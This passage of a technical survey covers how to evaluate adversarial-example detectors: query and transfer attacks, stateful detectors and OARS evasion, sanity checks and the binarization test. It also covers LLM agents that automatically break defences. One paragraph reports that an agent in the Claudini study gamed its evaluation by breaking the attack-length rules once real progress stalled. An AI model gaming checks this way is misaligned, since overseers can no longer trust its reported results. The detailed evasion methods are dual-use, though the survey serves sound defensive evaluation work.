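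| Kernel density | The 95% of training images that the defender used | Still succeeded | Same as the white-box attack (3.81) |

The baseline changes how the first row reads. The white-box attack on the extra-class network needed an average change of only 2.26, so secrecy seems to more than double the attacker's cost. But a secret network with no defence already required 5.1, and the detector added only 4% to that. (For the inner-layer detector, the paper gives the dataset of the transfer test as MNIST, although its other tests of that detector used CIFAR-10.)

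The kernel density attack worked just as well without access to the detector's internals because its white-box version had already relied on a small sample of the training images. The dropout attack transferred well because it already targeted many random versions of a network. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images that transfer needed changes about four times as large as those that don't, which accounts for most of the extra change the dropout attack needed there.

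The attacks behind these success rates had no fixed perturbation budget, and most of the average changes were large enough for people to notice. When the budget is fixed, transfer attacks are much less reliable. Tramèr and colleagues report that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% robustness.

Suppose a defence has a claimed robust accuracy of 40%. To refute the claim, an attacker has to succeed on more than 60% of images. A transfer attack that succeeds on 45% leaves the accuracy at 55%, which is consistent with the claim even if a better attack would reduce the accuracy to zero. Using the same architecture for the substitute model doesn't solve this, because two networks that start training from different random weights can differ greatly inside.

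### Learning from the system's answers

Score-based attacks need the class probabilities for each query, while decision-based attacks need only the label. NES, a score-based attack, estimates the gradient by trying $n$ random directions $u_i$ around the current image:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x+\sigma u_i,\,y)\,u_i$$

Directions that raise the loss get more weight, so the average points roughly along the true gradient. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step. Each step requires $n$ queries.

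The Boundary attack and HopSkipJump (HSJA) are decision-based. In a targeted attack, they start from a clean image of the target class and move it toward the source image while keeping its label the same. HSJA speeds this up by finding the decision boundary with a binary search and estimating the boundary's direction from nearby queries. Both attacks suit a system with a detector, because the attacker can count a rejection as a failed query. The starting image already has the target label and passes the detector, and the attack keeps only changes that preserve both properties, so it doesn't need an objective that combines the classifier and the detector.

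*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) measured how many queries such attacks take with an $L_\infty$ or size-normalised $L_2$ perturbation budget of 0.05. Depending on the attack, the median ranged from 760 to 6,447 on CIFAR-10 and from 3,066 to 69,509 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, more than half of the runs of a label-only version of NES did not finish within 100,000 queries.

Query attacks can also beat gradient attacks when the defence masks its gradients, which then give no useful direction. Rounded logits, for example, have a zero gradient, but an attacker can still find which way the loss rises by comparing the outputs at two points a small distance apart. Detectors that count, hash or look up nearest neighbours can have the same weakness.

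Tramèr and colleagues showed how much this can matter with a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero, so the network's scores jump after tiny changes to the image. Its developers, Xiao and colleagues, argued that transfer from an independently trained copy was the strongest black-box attack. They reported 13.1% accuracy for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with the defence and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. When Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope of the loss around each image from 20,000 random perturbations per step, accuracy fell to 0% and 0.16% respectively. Even an evaluator with full access to a detector should therefore run a query attack.

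### Detectors that remember queries

Query attacks send hundreds or thousands of nearly identical images. A stateful detector stores past queries and looks for this pattern instead of judging each image on its own. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first one for adversarial examples. A network encodes each query as a list of 256 numbers, chosen so that similar-looking images get similar lists. The detector computes the average distance from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbours among the same account's earlier queries. If that average is too small, the operator closes the account and clears its history.

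Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if a user sent them in random order. They measured security by the number of detections before an attack succeeds, since the attacker loses an account with each detection. An ordinary Boundary attack took 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, while label-only NES took 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both attacks used about 51 queries per account. The detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag anything, so it caught these attacks almost as early as it could.

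They then tried query blinding, in which the attacker alters each query enough to look unrelated to the others while keeping the model's answer informative. Randomly changing the brightness gave NES a 55% success rate with 264 detections. Using a network trained to produce varied copies of an image raised the success rate to 76% and cut detections to 97, or about 138 queries per account. An untargeted attack that trained a local substitute model on a few thousand widely spaced queries triggered 82 detections but succeeded 14% of the time.

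Whether 97 detections is a lot depends on how much an account costs. Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who has one account and somehow knows when the next query would trigger a detection. If the detector stores queries for 100 hours, this attacker would have to wait more than a year to avoid 97 detections.

Li and colleagues assumed instead that attackers can easily get new accounts. Their detector, Blacklight, compares each query with earlier queries from all users and rejects suspicious queries without closing accounts. For a CIFAR-10 image, it rounds the 3,072 pixel values coarsely and takes all 3,053 runs of 20 consecutive values. It hashes each run with a secret random value and keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint. It rejects the query if more than 25 of these hashes match an earlier query's fingerprint. Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 runs, so a slightly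 altered image usually keeps most of its fingerprint.

Blacklight flagged most attacks within two to seven queries, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Attackers who kept switching accounts beat the detector by Chen and colleagues 78% to 100% of the time. It flagged fewer than 2% of their queries, as expected if it clears its history after each detection and then needs 50 more queries before it can flag another.

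### What a rejection reveals

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack strategy based on the fact that a rejection reveals that a query was too similar to an earlier one. The strategy, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), first uses rejections to learn roughly how far apart queries must be. It then spaces the attack's queries at that distance and replaces any that the detector still rejects. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector is running.

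The table shows results against Blacklight, with the average number of queries per successful attack. Each test used 100 images. No unmodified attack succeeded on either dataset.

| Attack | Model's answer | With OARS, CIFAR-10 | With OARS, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Probabilities | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | Probabilities | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HSJA | Label | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
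| QEBA | Label | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | Label | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary | Label | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

Attacks that estimate gradients had to learn how far apart to space their queries. When Feng and colleagues only replaced rejected queries, without adjusting the spacing, NES, HSJA and QEBA still failed every time against Blacklight. Query blinding alone had also failed for all but a few attacks, mainly Square. At commercial prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the detector added less than $1 to the cost of an NES attack on CIFAR-10 and about $18 in the most expensive case, HSJA on ImageNet.

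Making Blacklight stricter helped little. Raising its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million images, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining Blacklight with PIHA, which hashes an image's visual texture, left success rates between 63% and 95%. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of such detectors, so the conflict between catching attacks and accepting ordinary queries is not just the result of one badly chosen threshold.

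The defender could hide rejections by returning random labels. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker might still recognise random labels from their distribution. Random labels also create errors, since a user who sends the same unaltered image twice may get a wrong label.

*AdvQDet* (2024) compares queries using CLIP, a large pretrained image encoder. It detected six OARS attacks within three queries on average and cut their success rate to 0%. In the same tests, the attacks succeeded against Blacklight and PIHA 37% to 100% of the time, so they were working. The evaluation also included an attacker who knows every detail of the detector but can't see inside the classifier.

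### Does evasion require excessive noise?

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second signal to query similarity. Its detector first groups similar queries, using a fingerprint like Blacklight's with extra randomness. It then tracks the probability that the classifier gives to the first query's label across the group. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so this probability tends to drift. The detector flags the group if a statistical test for correlation over time gives a p-value below 0.025.

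Lee and colleagues mixed 50 attack queries with about 7,000 harmless ones, including 2,000 frames from camera footage. Averaged over five attacks, the detection rate was 1.00 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the false positive rate was 0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet. The abstract gives 0.06 as the maximum false positive rate, but the rate for the Boundary attack on ImageNet was 0.09. The paper also defines this rate in two ways. If it is the share of harmless queries that are flagged, 0.06 means about 420 false alarms. If it is the share of flagged queries that are harmless, 0.06 means about three.

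To test adaptive attacks, they ran OARS against the first phase alone. The table gives the noise that OARS chose and how often it succeeded within 50,000 queries.

| Attack and dataset | Noise, new detector | Success | Noise, Blacklight | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA, CIFAR-10 | ±13.7 | 0% | ±6.5 | 0% |
| Boundary, CIFAR-10 | SD 8.1 | 0% | SD 4.0 | 0% |
| HSJA, ImageNet | ±17.9 | 0% | ±8.1 | 35% (23,075 queries) |
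| Boundary, ImageNet | SD 8.8 | 0% | SD 4.7 | 55% (41,073 queries) |

Lee and colleagues found that OARS needed about twice as much noise to get past their detector as to get past Blacklight. They conclude that the noise makes the attack useless, but their results don't establish this, mainly because the attack seems to have been weak. On CIFAR-10 it never beat Blacklight, although Feng and colleagues had succeeded 82% of the time with HSJA and 98% with the Boundary attack. Evaluators whose attack can't beat a detector that others have already broken should fix the attack before testing a new detector with it. Lee and colleagues also say that HSJA takes 20,000 to 24,000 queries with no defence, whereas Li and colleagues measured a median of 957 on CIFAR-10 and 12,625 on ImageNet. Different settings may explain part of that gap.

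The test also used only 20 images per dataset. Zero successes in 20 attempts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 14%. Neither of the two attacks was NES or QEBA, which did best or nearly best against Blacklight on CIFAR-10.

The perturbation budget limits only the final image, so an attacker can send very noisy queries and still end with a small change, as long as the answers remain informative. Lee and colleagues beat Blacklight by changing one pixel in each stretch of the image that it hashes, which alters the fingerprint without adding noise everywhere. Their own fingerprint uses secret randomness to prevent this, and an attack designed against it would be a better test than OARS alone.

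The second phase also needs an adaptive attack. Lee and colleagues treat a series of noisy copies of one image as harmless, and their detector correctly accepted all 200 such series. But NES sends a batch of noisy copies for every gradient estimate, and the order of the queries within a batch carries no information. The detector caught HSJA, which mixes similar batches with binary searches, so it's unclear whether NES would evade it.

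### Setting up a fair test

An attack's success rate against a stateful detector is hard to interpret without the query limit. Li and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries, Lee and colleagues 50,000, and Chen and colleagues 200,000 in some tests and 5 million in another. The limit must be high enough for the attack to succeed on the unprotected model. The 0% success rate of label-only NES against Blacklight on ImageNet is weak evidence for the detector, since most of those attacks didn't finish even without a defence. Plotting the success rate against the number of queries, with and without the detector, shows how much the detector slows the attacker down.

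The evaluator also has to specify the number of accounts, whether they share one query store, and how long the store lasts. Feng and colleagues beat Chen and colleagues' per-account detector by spreading ordinary attacks, without OARS adjustments, over several accounts. Square needed two accounts, SurFree three, and HSJA 21, and all six attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. These counts are far below the 288 accounts in the original evaluation because the attacks needed only 67 to 1,063 queries. If the accounts share a store, the attacker may be able to wait until the defender clears it. Li and colleagues calculated that HSJA would need 1,092 daily resets, or about three years, but OARS makes that wait unnecessary.

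A stateful detector can't detect a transfer attack, because the attack may need only one query. To address this, Chen and colleagues combined their stateful detector with a classifier trained on adversarial images from other networks. The combination cut the success rate of an untargeted Carlini-Wagner transfer attack from 59.1% to 16.4%, but raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%. A test of the whole system should include transfer attacks and report the added errors on clean images.

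Finally, the FPR has to be measured on the kind of traffic the system will receive. Blacklight's FPR was below 0.1% on test sets of distinct photographs. Lee and colleagues gave it 100 series of 50 camera frames per dataset, and it flagged all 100 for CIFAR-10 and 96 for ImageNet. After they tuned it to stop these false alarms, it caught only 53 of 100 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 of 100 on ImageNet. Users who send video frames, several shots of the same scene or a photo that many others are sharing will trigger a similarity detector in the same way. The evaluator should set the threshold on traffic that includes such users, and then run every attack at that threshold.

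## Checking that the attack was strong enough

An attack on a detector can fail because the detector is robust or because the attack is weak, and an evaluator can't tell which from the success rate alone. But some results are impossible for a competent attack, so a reader who spots one knows that the evaluation is flawed without breaking the detector. An evaluator can also try the attack on a system that definitely has an adversarial example and check whether the attack finds it.

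### Results that a strong attack would not produce

An attacker who knows about the detector can always use the images from an oblivious attack, which ignores the detector. If an adaptive attack beats the system less often than the oblivious one, its search has therefore gone wrong, often because the detector's term dominates the loss. Equal success rates are also suspicious, since they suggest that the detector's term had no effect, unless the oblivious attack already succeeds nearly every time.

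An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget should always succeed. For an ordinary classifier, an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5 is enough, because the attacker can turn every image the same grey. A detector may reject grey images, so the evaluator should raise the budget to 1.0, which lets the attacker replace the image with any clean image from another class. The detector accepts most clean images, and the attacker needs only one. If the attack still fails, it is missing adversarial examples that exist, and it may be missing them at 8/255 too.

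Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes two papers at a leading security conference that broke this rule. One claimed more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, where a ten-class classifier can't exceed 10%. The other plotted results for budgets up to 2.5, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1, and reported an attack success rate of about 30% there.

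Random noise shouldn't beat a gradient attack with the same budget. The gradient is supposed to show which way to change the input, so if random noise does better, the gradients are useless or misleading.

A large gap between the results of similar losses is another warning sign. Cross-entropy and margin losses both reward a wrong label, so they should give similar results. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran the same step-size-adjusting version of PGD with two losses on one component of the detector by Yu and colleagues. Cross-entropy left 3% robust accuracy, while a margin loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR) left 68%. On another detector, deep neural rejection, the figures were 2% and 20%. Testing with DLR alone would have greatly overestimated robustness in both cases.

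Pintor and colleagues traced the second gap to the DLR loss, which divides the margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Deep neural rejection gives low, nearly equal scores to images unlike its training data, so the divisor is tiny and the loss saturates.

Finally, the evaluator should increase the number of steps and random restarts until the result stops changing. If doubling the steps still lowers the robust accuracy, the reported figure is too high. An ensemble defence by Pang and colleagues had 48% accuracy against 10 steps of PGD but 0% against 100. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the generative detector by Yin and colleagues, extra steps and restarts barely changed the result. But a stable result doesn't prove that the attack was strong, because an attack whose gradient is zero gives the same result after 10 steps as after 10,000.

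### Six indicators inside the search

These warning signs appear in the final results. Pintor and colleagues also monitor the attack's search, using six indicators that each point to a likely fix.

| Indicator | When it fires | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss at 100 random points within an $L_2$ distance of 0.001 differs from the loss at the image by at least 10% on average | Use EOT |
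| Silent success | The last image fails, although an earlier one in the same search succeeded | Keep the best image, not the last |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total fall in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The image beats the model under attack but not the real system | Include the missing component in the attack |
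| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no budget limit | Change the loss |

For the fourth indicator, the evaluator records the lowest loss found so far at each step. Suppose this loss starts at 5.0, reaches 1.2 at step 90 and ends at 1.0 at step 100. It fell by 4.0 in total, and 0.2 of that, or 5%, came in the last 10 steps, so the indicator fires and the attack needs more steps.

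Pintor and colleagues check the first two indicators on ten images before the attack, because a full run is pointless without usable gradients. After the attack, they check the next three, apply the fixes and repeat the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and no indicator has detected a problem, they try the unlimited attack on ten images.

Silent success was common at the time of the study because the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image of the search, even if an earlier one had been adversarial. This matters for switching attacks on detectors, which can succeed at one step and no longer fool the classifier at the next. The transfer failure indicator exposes oblivious attacks, which ignore the detector. For these attacks, it flags every image that fools the classifier but that the detector rejects.

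Yu and colleagues originally tested their detector component with a 50-step PGD attack that omitted the sign operation, which left 77% robust accuracy. Two indicators suggested that this attack was too weak, because the search was incomplete on 74% of the images and the unlimited attack failed on eight images out of ten. Normalising the gradient and running 100 steps reduced the accuracy to 1%. Deep neural rejection treats "adversarial" as an extra class. Its original attack also left out normalisation and sometimes got stuck in that class. With more steps and a loss that avoids the extra class, robust accuracy fell from 75% to 3%.

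The indicators cover only known failures, so a stronger attack may exist even if none of them is triggered. A triggered indicator also doesn't prove that a defence is weak. In a separate test of six robust classifiers, the unlimited attack got stuck on some images for every classifier, but Pintor and colleagues reported no stronger attack on those classifiers.

### The binarization test

An evaluator can get more direct evidence by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into the binarization test. The test changes only the network's last layer, so whatever makes the earlier layers hard to attack remains in place.

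Write the classifier as a feature extractor $f^*$, which contains every layer but the last, followed by a linear layer that produces the logits. The test repeats these steps for each clean image $x_c$:

1. Sample inner points, which are random images well inside the budget around $x_c$. Zimmermann and colleagues usually took 999 and added $x_c$ itself.
2. Sample one or more boundary points at exactly the full budget $\epsilon$. Zimmermann and colleagues usually took one, moving every pixel up or down by the full 8/255.
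3. Run all these images through $f^*$ and train a new linear layer $g$ to give the inner points label 0 and the boundary points label 1. Rescale its weights so that its scores cover a similar range to the original logits.
4. Check that $g$ labels every sampled point correctly, and skip the image if it doesn't.
5. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the new two-class network $h(x)=g(f^*(x))$. The attack succeeds if it finds an image within the budget that gets label 1.

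The clean image has label 0, and the boundary point is within the budget and has label 1. An adversarial example therefore exists, so a failed attack can't be a sign of robustness. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and set the pass mark at 0.95.

A high score is meaningful only if the planted example is hard to find. To measure how hard it was, Zimmermann and colleagues also tried 400 random points within the budget for each image. A score of 0.96 shows that an attack can search if random guessing scores 0.05, but it shows very little if random guessing scores 0.90.

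The evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner points or by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted point. Suppose that, before the cut-off is set, the new layer gives the highest-scoring inner point a 2 and the planted point a 3. Any cut-off between them labels both correctly, but a cut-off of 2.999 leaves far fewer images with label 1 than a cut-off of 2.5. Zimmermann and colleagues set the cut-off 99.9% of the way from the highest inner score to the planted point's score.

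One of their examples shows why this helps. Three attacks on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues left it with 32%, 8% and 0.7% robust accuracy. As the boundary moved closer to the planted point, the two weaker attacks scored lower on the test, while the strongest still succeeded every time.

Even a good attack can fail a test that is too hard, because the modified network may be harder to beat than the original. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and relaxing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack doesn't reach that level at any setting, it fails the test. If it does, the evaluator compares its score with that of random guessing at the same setting.

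### Two versions for detectors

If the defense includes a detector, the planted image must also get past it. In the regular version of the test, the evaluator leaves the detector unchanged and draws boundary points until the detector accepts one. Feature-matching attacks also need a guide image, so the evaluator samples points outside the budget, at 1.75 times $\epsilon$, that the detector accepts, and trains $g$ to give them label 1 as well.

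An attack can pass this version without taking the detector into account. The detector was tuned for the original classification task, so it may reject few of the images that fool the new two-class network. To catch such attacks, the inverted version reverses the detector's decision. The planted point is now one the detector rejects, and the attack has to find an image that the network labels 1 and the detector rejects.

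An attack has to pass both versions. Suppose an attack ignores the detector and always reaches label 1, and the detector rejects 10% of the resulting images. The attack then scores about 0.90 on the regular version and 0.10 on the inverted one. If the detector rejected half of the images, the attack would score about 0.50 on both. To score above 0.95 on both, the attack has to find images that the detector accepts in one version and rejects in the other, which requires using the detector's output.

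The printed pseudocode for the regular version keeps boundary points with $d(z)=1$, but it defines these as the points the detector rejects. Anyone reimplementing the test should follow the written description and keep the accepted points.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the evaluations of three published detectors, each set to a false positive rate of 5%. The lower score from the two versions of the test counts. All three original attacks failed the test.

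| Detector | Original attack | Later attack |
|---|---|---|
| Logit changes under noise (Roth and colleagues) | Below 0.95 | Passed |
| Honeypot (Shan and colleagues) | Below 0.95 | Higher, but still below 0.95 |
| ML-LOO (Yang and colleagues) | 0.26 regular, 0.63 inverted | 0.99 |

Nobody outside the original team had re-evaluated ML-LOO, a detector based on how much each part of the input contributes to the prediction. The attack in its original evaluation targeted only the classifier. The two scores add up to 0.89, roughly what one would expect if the attack reached label 1 about nine times in ten and left the detector's verdict to chance. Zimmermann and colleagues built a new attack, combining PGD on the classifier with feature matching, that reduced robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

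The later attack by Bryniarski and colleagues broke the honeypot detector but still failed the test, so a stronger attack probably exists.

### What the test caught and missed

Overall, 11 of the 13 original evaluations failed, including those of defences without detectors. In the most extreme case, an attack on Sarkar and colleagues' training method found the planted example only 4% of the time. Because of a coding error, the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using running statistics, kept updating those statistics during the attack, so the model changed as the attack ran. Freezing the statistics and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score to 1.0 and cut robust accuracy from 60% to at most 1%.

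The two evaluations that passed were also flawed, though neither involved a detector. In one, the attack moved images away from the classifier's predicted label rather than the true one. When the classifier had already mislabelled an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't reveal this flaw because its two-class network always labels the clean image correctly, so the predicted and true labels are the same. In the other, random guessing found the planted example more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to be useful.

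All 13 evaluations were wrong, so these results don't show how often the test would fail a sound evaluation. The later attacks suggest that it sometimes would, since four of the 13 failed the test even though they had broken the defences. A low score is therefore a reason to improve the attack, but is little evidence of how robust the defence is.

The test also needs changes for classifiers that don't end in a linear layer, such as nearest-neighbour methods, and may be impossible for some generative classifiers.

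### When one line of code is the defence

Coding errors in an attack can make a defence look robust. A well-documented case is Sabre, a defence that appeared at a security conference in 2024. Sabre filters each image and passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier, so it isn't a detector. Its developers claimed that it cut the success rate of the best CIFAR-10 attacks at 8/255 from 29% to 11%.

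Sabre's published results contained warning signs. On a speech dataset, its reported accuracy was 84% with no attack and 96% after 20 steps of PGD. The developers attributed the increase to the filter removing noise, but Carlini pointed out that an "attack" that returned the input unchanged would then be stronger than theirs. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* notes that the evaluation used no gradient-free attack and no random noise, and that 100 steps of PGD was a weaker attack than a single step. The evaluation also reported that attacks on ordinary adversarial training succeeded more than 70% of the time on MNIST, while the established figure is about 11%, which made Sabre look like a much bigger improvement.

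Carlini broke four successive versions of the code with tiny edits.

| Version | What blocked the attack | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | BPDA replaced the filter's usable gradient with a worse one | Remove BPDA | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| First revision | A rounding step had a gradient pointing the wrong way | Add BPDA around the rounding | 0% on CIFAR-10, 79% on MNIST |
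| Second revision | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding when computing the attack | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Third revision | PGD raised the accuracy to 100% | Reverse the direction of the steps | 4% on CIFAR-10 |

The MNIST figure for the first revision is an exception, with attacks succeeding only 21% of the time. This robustness came from a single step rather than the rest of Sabre. The step turned every pixel fully black or white, which removes most small changes to a digit, and earlier work had found that attacks succeed 13% of the time against it alone. With eleven grey levels instead of two, the attack succeeded every time.

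The rounding function in the first revision shows how code can produce a gradient that is correct but useless. For a scaled pixel value $u$ and a small constant $c$, the code computes

$$r(u) = \lfloor u\rfloor - c\,u + \mathbb{1}\{(1+c)\,u-\lfloor u\rfloor \ge 0.5\}$$

where $\lfloor u\rfloor$ is $u$ rounded down. With $c=0.01$, the values 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6 become 2.968, 2.966 and 3.964. The output rises overall, because it jumps by about 1 at each rounding point, but between the jumps it falls with a slope of $-c$. Gradient descent sees only that slope and moves the pixel in the wrong direction.

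An evaluator who checked this gradient by changing the input very slightly would get the same negative slope and conclude that the code was right. The change has to be larger than one rounding interval. An evaluator attacking a detector that rounds or counts should also run the attack both with and without BPDA, because omitting it was the mistake in one version of Sabre and including it was the mistake in another.

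### Can the checks and the attacks be automated?

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to remove many of these errors. It runs a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square, which uses no gradients. It became a standard test for robust classifiers.

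AutoAttack can't be applied directly to detectors, because its four attacks use the class scores of a single classifier and have no place for a separate rejection rule. Running them on the classifier alone is an oblivious attack. Adding "adversarial" as an extra class doesn't solve the problem, because an untargeted attack aims for any label but the true one and would count a rejected image as a success. The evaluator would have to run only targeted attacks, with ordinary classes as the targets, and choose a loss that works with the detector's scores. Croce and Hein described AutoAttack as a complement to adaptive attacks, not a replacement.

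In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each has to be tuned to its defence. Pintor and colleagues largely agreed a year later. Their code can detect when an attack ignores part of a defence, but a person still has to build that part into the attack and choose a better loss.

Language-model agents, which write and run code on their own, have weakened that position. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the source code of published defences and asked them to produce 1,000 adversarial images for each one. Their benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, has 51 implementations from research projects and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. A defence counts as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

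In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a combination of the strongest agents broke 87% of the teaching examples and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4, the best single model mentioned, broke 79% and 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching examples but only 13% of the real defences.

The agents worked in four stages, so the results show where they got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defences in the preprint, got 31 of the 51 defences to run correctly, made 22 of those differentiable, and produced a working single-step attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. Many failures had nothing to do with security. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Other failures did involve security. When a defence had misleading gradients, the agents never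 found the right fix, and one agent wrote its own gradient that returned the sum of the pixels.

In the preprint, agents reduced the accuracy of two defences that use detection, BAARD and MagNet, from 94% and 71% to almost zero. But they failed to halve the accuracy of the detector by Yu and colleagues or of the honeypot detector, although people had already defeated both. An agent's failure to break a new detector is therefore weak evidence of robustness. These agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, though, and newer models would probably do better.

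Agents have since become good enough to improve the attack algorithms themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), they wrote attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 published methods, mostly by combining and tuning existing ideas. The paper proposes such agents as the minimum test for any new defence. Human attackers still have a role, because *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that experts routinely beat language-model defences that automated attacks can't. But the 2020 claim no longer fully holds, since agents have written working attacks on over a third of the real image defences they tried to break.

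An agent's success also needs checking. When the agents in *Claudini* stopped finding real improvements, one began to game the evaluation, for example by making the attack text longer than the rules allowed. An agent attacking an image detector could similarly exceed the perturbation budget or loosen the threshold. Evaluators should therefore recompute the budget, the label and the detector's output for every image the agents return, using the original code and the threshold fixed in advance.

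## Checking whether a detection claim is plausible

Without code to attack, a reader can still ask what else would have to be true if a paper's results were right. Tramèr proved that anyone who has a robust detector can use it to build a classifier that withstands changes half as large as those the detector handles. Researchers have attacked robust classifiers with standard methods for years, so the best known classifier is a good benchmark for a new detector.

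### Turning a detector into a classifier

As before, let $h$ be the classifier and detector combined, which outputs either a label or the rejection symbol $\bot$. Suppose $h$ has an error rate of $\alpha$ on clean images, counting rejections as errors, and a robust risk with detection of $\beta$ at budget $\epsilon$. The theorem constructs a classifier $\tilde f$ that always outputs a label. Its clean error is at most $\alpha$, and its robust risk, the share of images that an attacker can get mislabelled, is at most $\beta$ at budget $\epsilon/2$.

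Given an image $\hat x$, which may be altered, $\tilde f$ works as follows:

1. Run $h$ on $\hat x$. If $h$ accepts the image, output its label.
2. If $h$ rejects it, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $h$ accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

An example with a single input value shows where the half comes from. Suppose a clean cat input has the value 0 and the budget is 8. The detector $h$ accepts inputs from −3 to 3 as "cat", rejects those between 3 and 9, and accepts those from 9 upwards as "dog". If an attacker moves the cat to 4, $h$ rejects it, and $\tilde f$ searches from 0 to 8. Every accepted input in that range is labelled "cat", so $\tilde f$ outputs "cat". If the attacker moves it to 5.5, more than half the budget, $\tilde f$ searches from 1.5 to 9.5 and may find an input labelled "dog".

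The proof shows that if an attacker can beat $\tilde f$ on a clean image $x$ with a budget of $\epsilon/2$, an attacker can beat $h$ on $x$ with a budget of $\epsilon$. Suppose $\tilde f$ mislabels some $\hat x$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. The wrong label came from one of the three steps.

- **Step 1.** The detector accepted $\hat x$ with a wrong label. Since $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, $h$ fails on $x$.
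- **Step 2.** The search found an image $x'$ that $h$ accepts with a wrong label. By the triangle inequality, $d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x') \le \epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$, so $h$ fails on $x$ again.
- **Step 3.** The detector rejects everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. That includes $x$ itself, and rejecting a clean image counts as a failure.

So $\tilde f$ fails on no more images than $h$ does. On clean images, $\tilde f$ gives the same label as $h$ whenever $h$ accepts, so its clean error is no higher than $h$'s.

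The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to messages so that a receiver can detect or repair errors. Suppose the only valid messages are 000 and 111. Turning one into the other takes three flips, so a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits. It can repair only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. In Tramèr's analogy, a clean image is a valid message, the attacker's change is the error, and $\tilde f$ is the receiver that looks for a valid message nearby.

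### Turning a classifier into a detector

The reduction also works in the other direction. Given a classifier $f$ with robust risk $\beta$ at $\epsilon/2$, Tramèr builds a detector that searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of the input for an image that $f$ labels differently. The detector rejects the input if it finds one and otherwise outputs $f$'s label for the input. Its robust risk with detection is at most $\beta$ at budget $\epsilon$.

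To see why, take a clean image $x$ whose label $y$ no attacker can change within $\epsilon/2$, and suppose the detector accepts an altered version $\hat x$, at most $\epsilon$ away, with the label $\hat y$. The midpoint between the two images is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. Its label must be $y$, because $f$ is robust around $x$, and also $\hat y$, because the detector found no other label around $\hat x$, so $y = \hat y$. Tramèr states this result for any distance measure, but the proof needs a midpoint, which $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ provide but some measures don't.

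This detector loses clean accuracy because it also rejects every clean image close to a decision boundary. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists a CIFAR-10 network with 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack at 8/255 (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). If 73.71% is the network's true robust accuracy, the construction would give a detector with 73.71% robust accuracy at 16/255. But the detector's clean accuracy would also be 73.71%, since it would reject about a fifth of the clean images that the network labels correctly. The first construction avoids this loss of clean accuracy.

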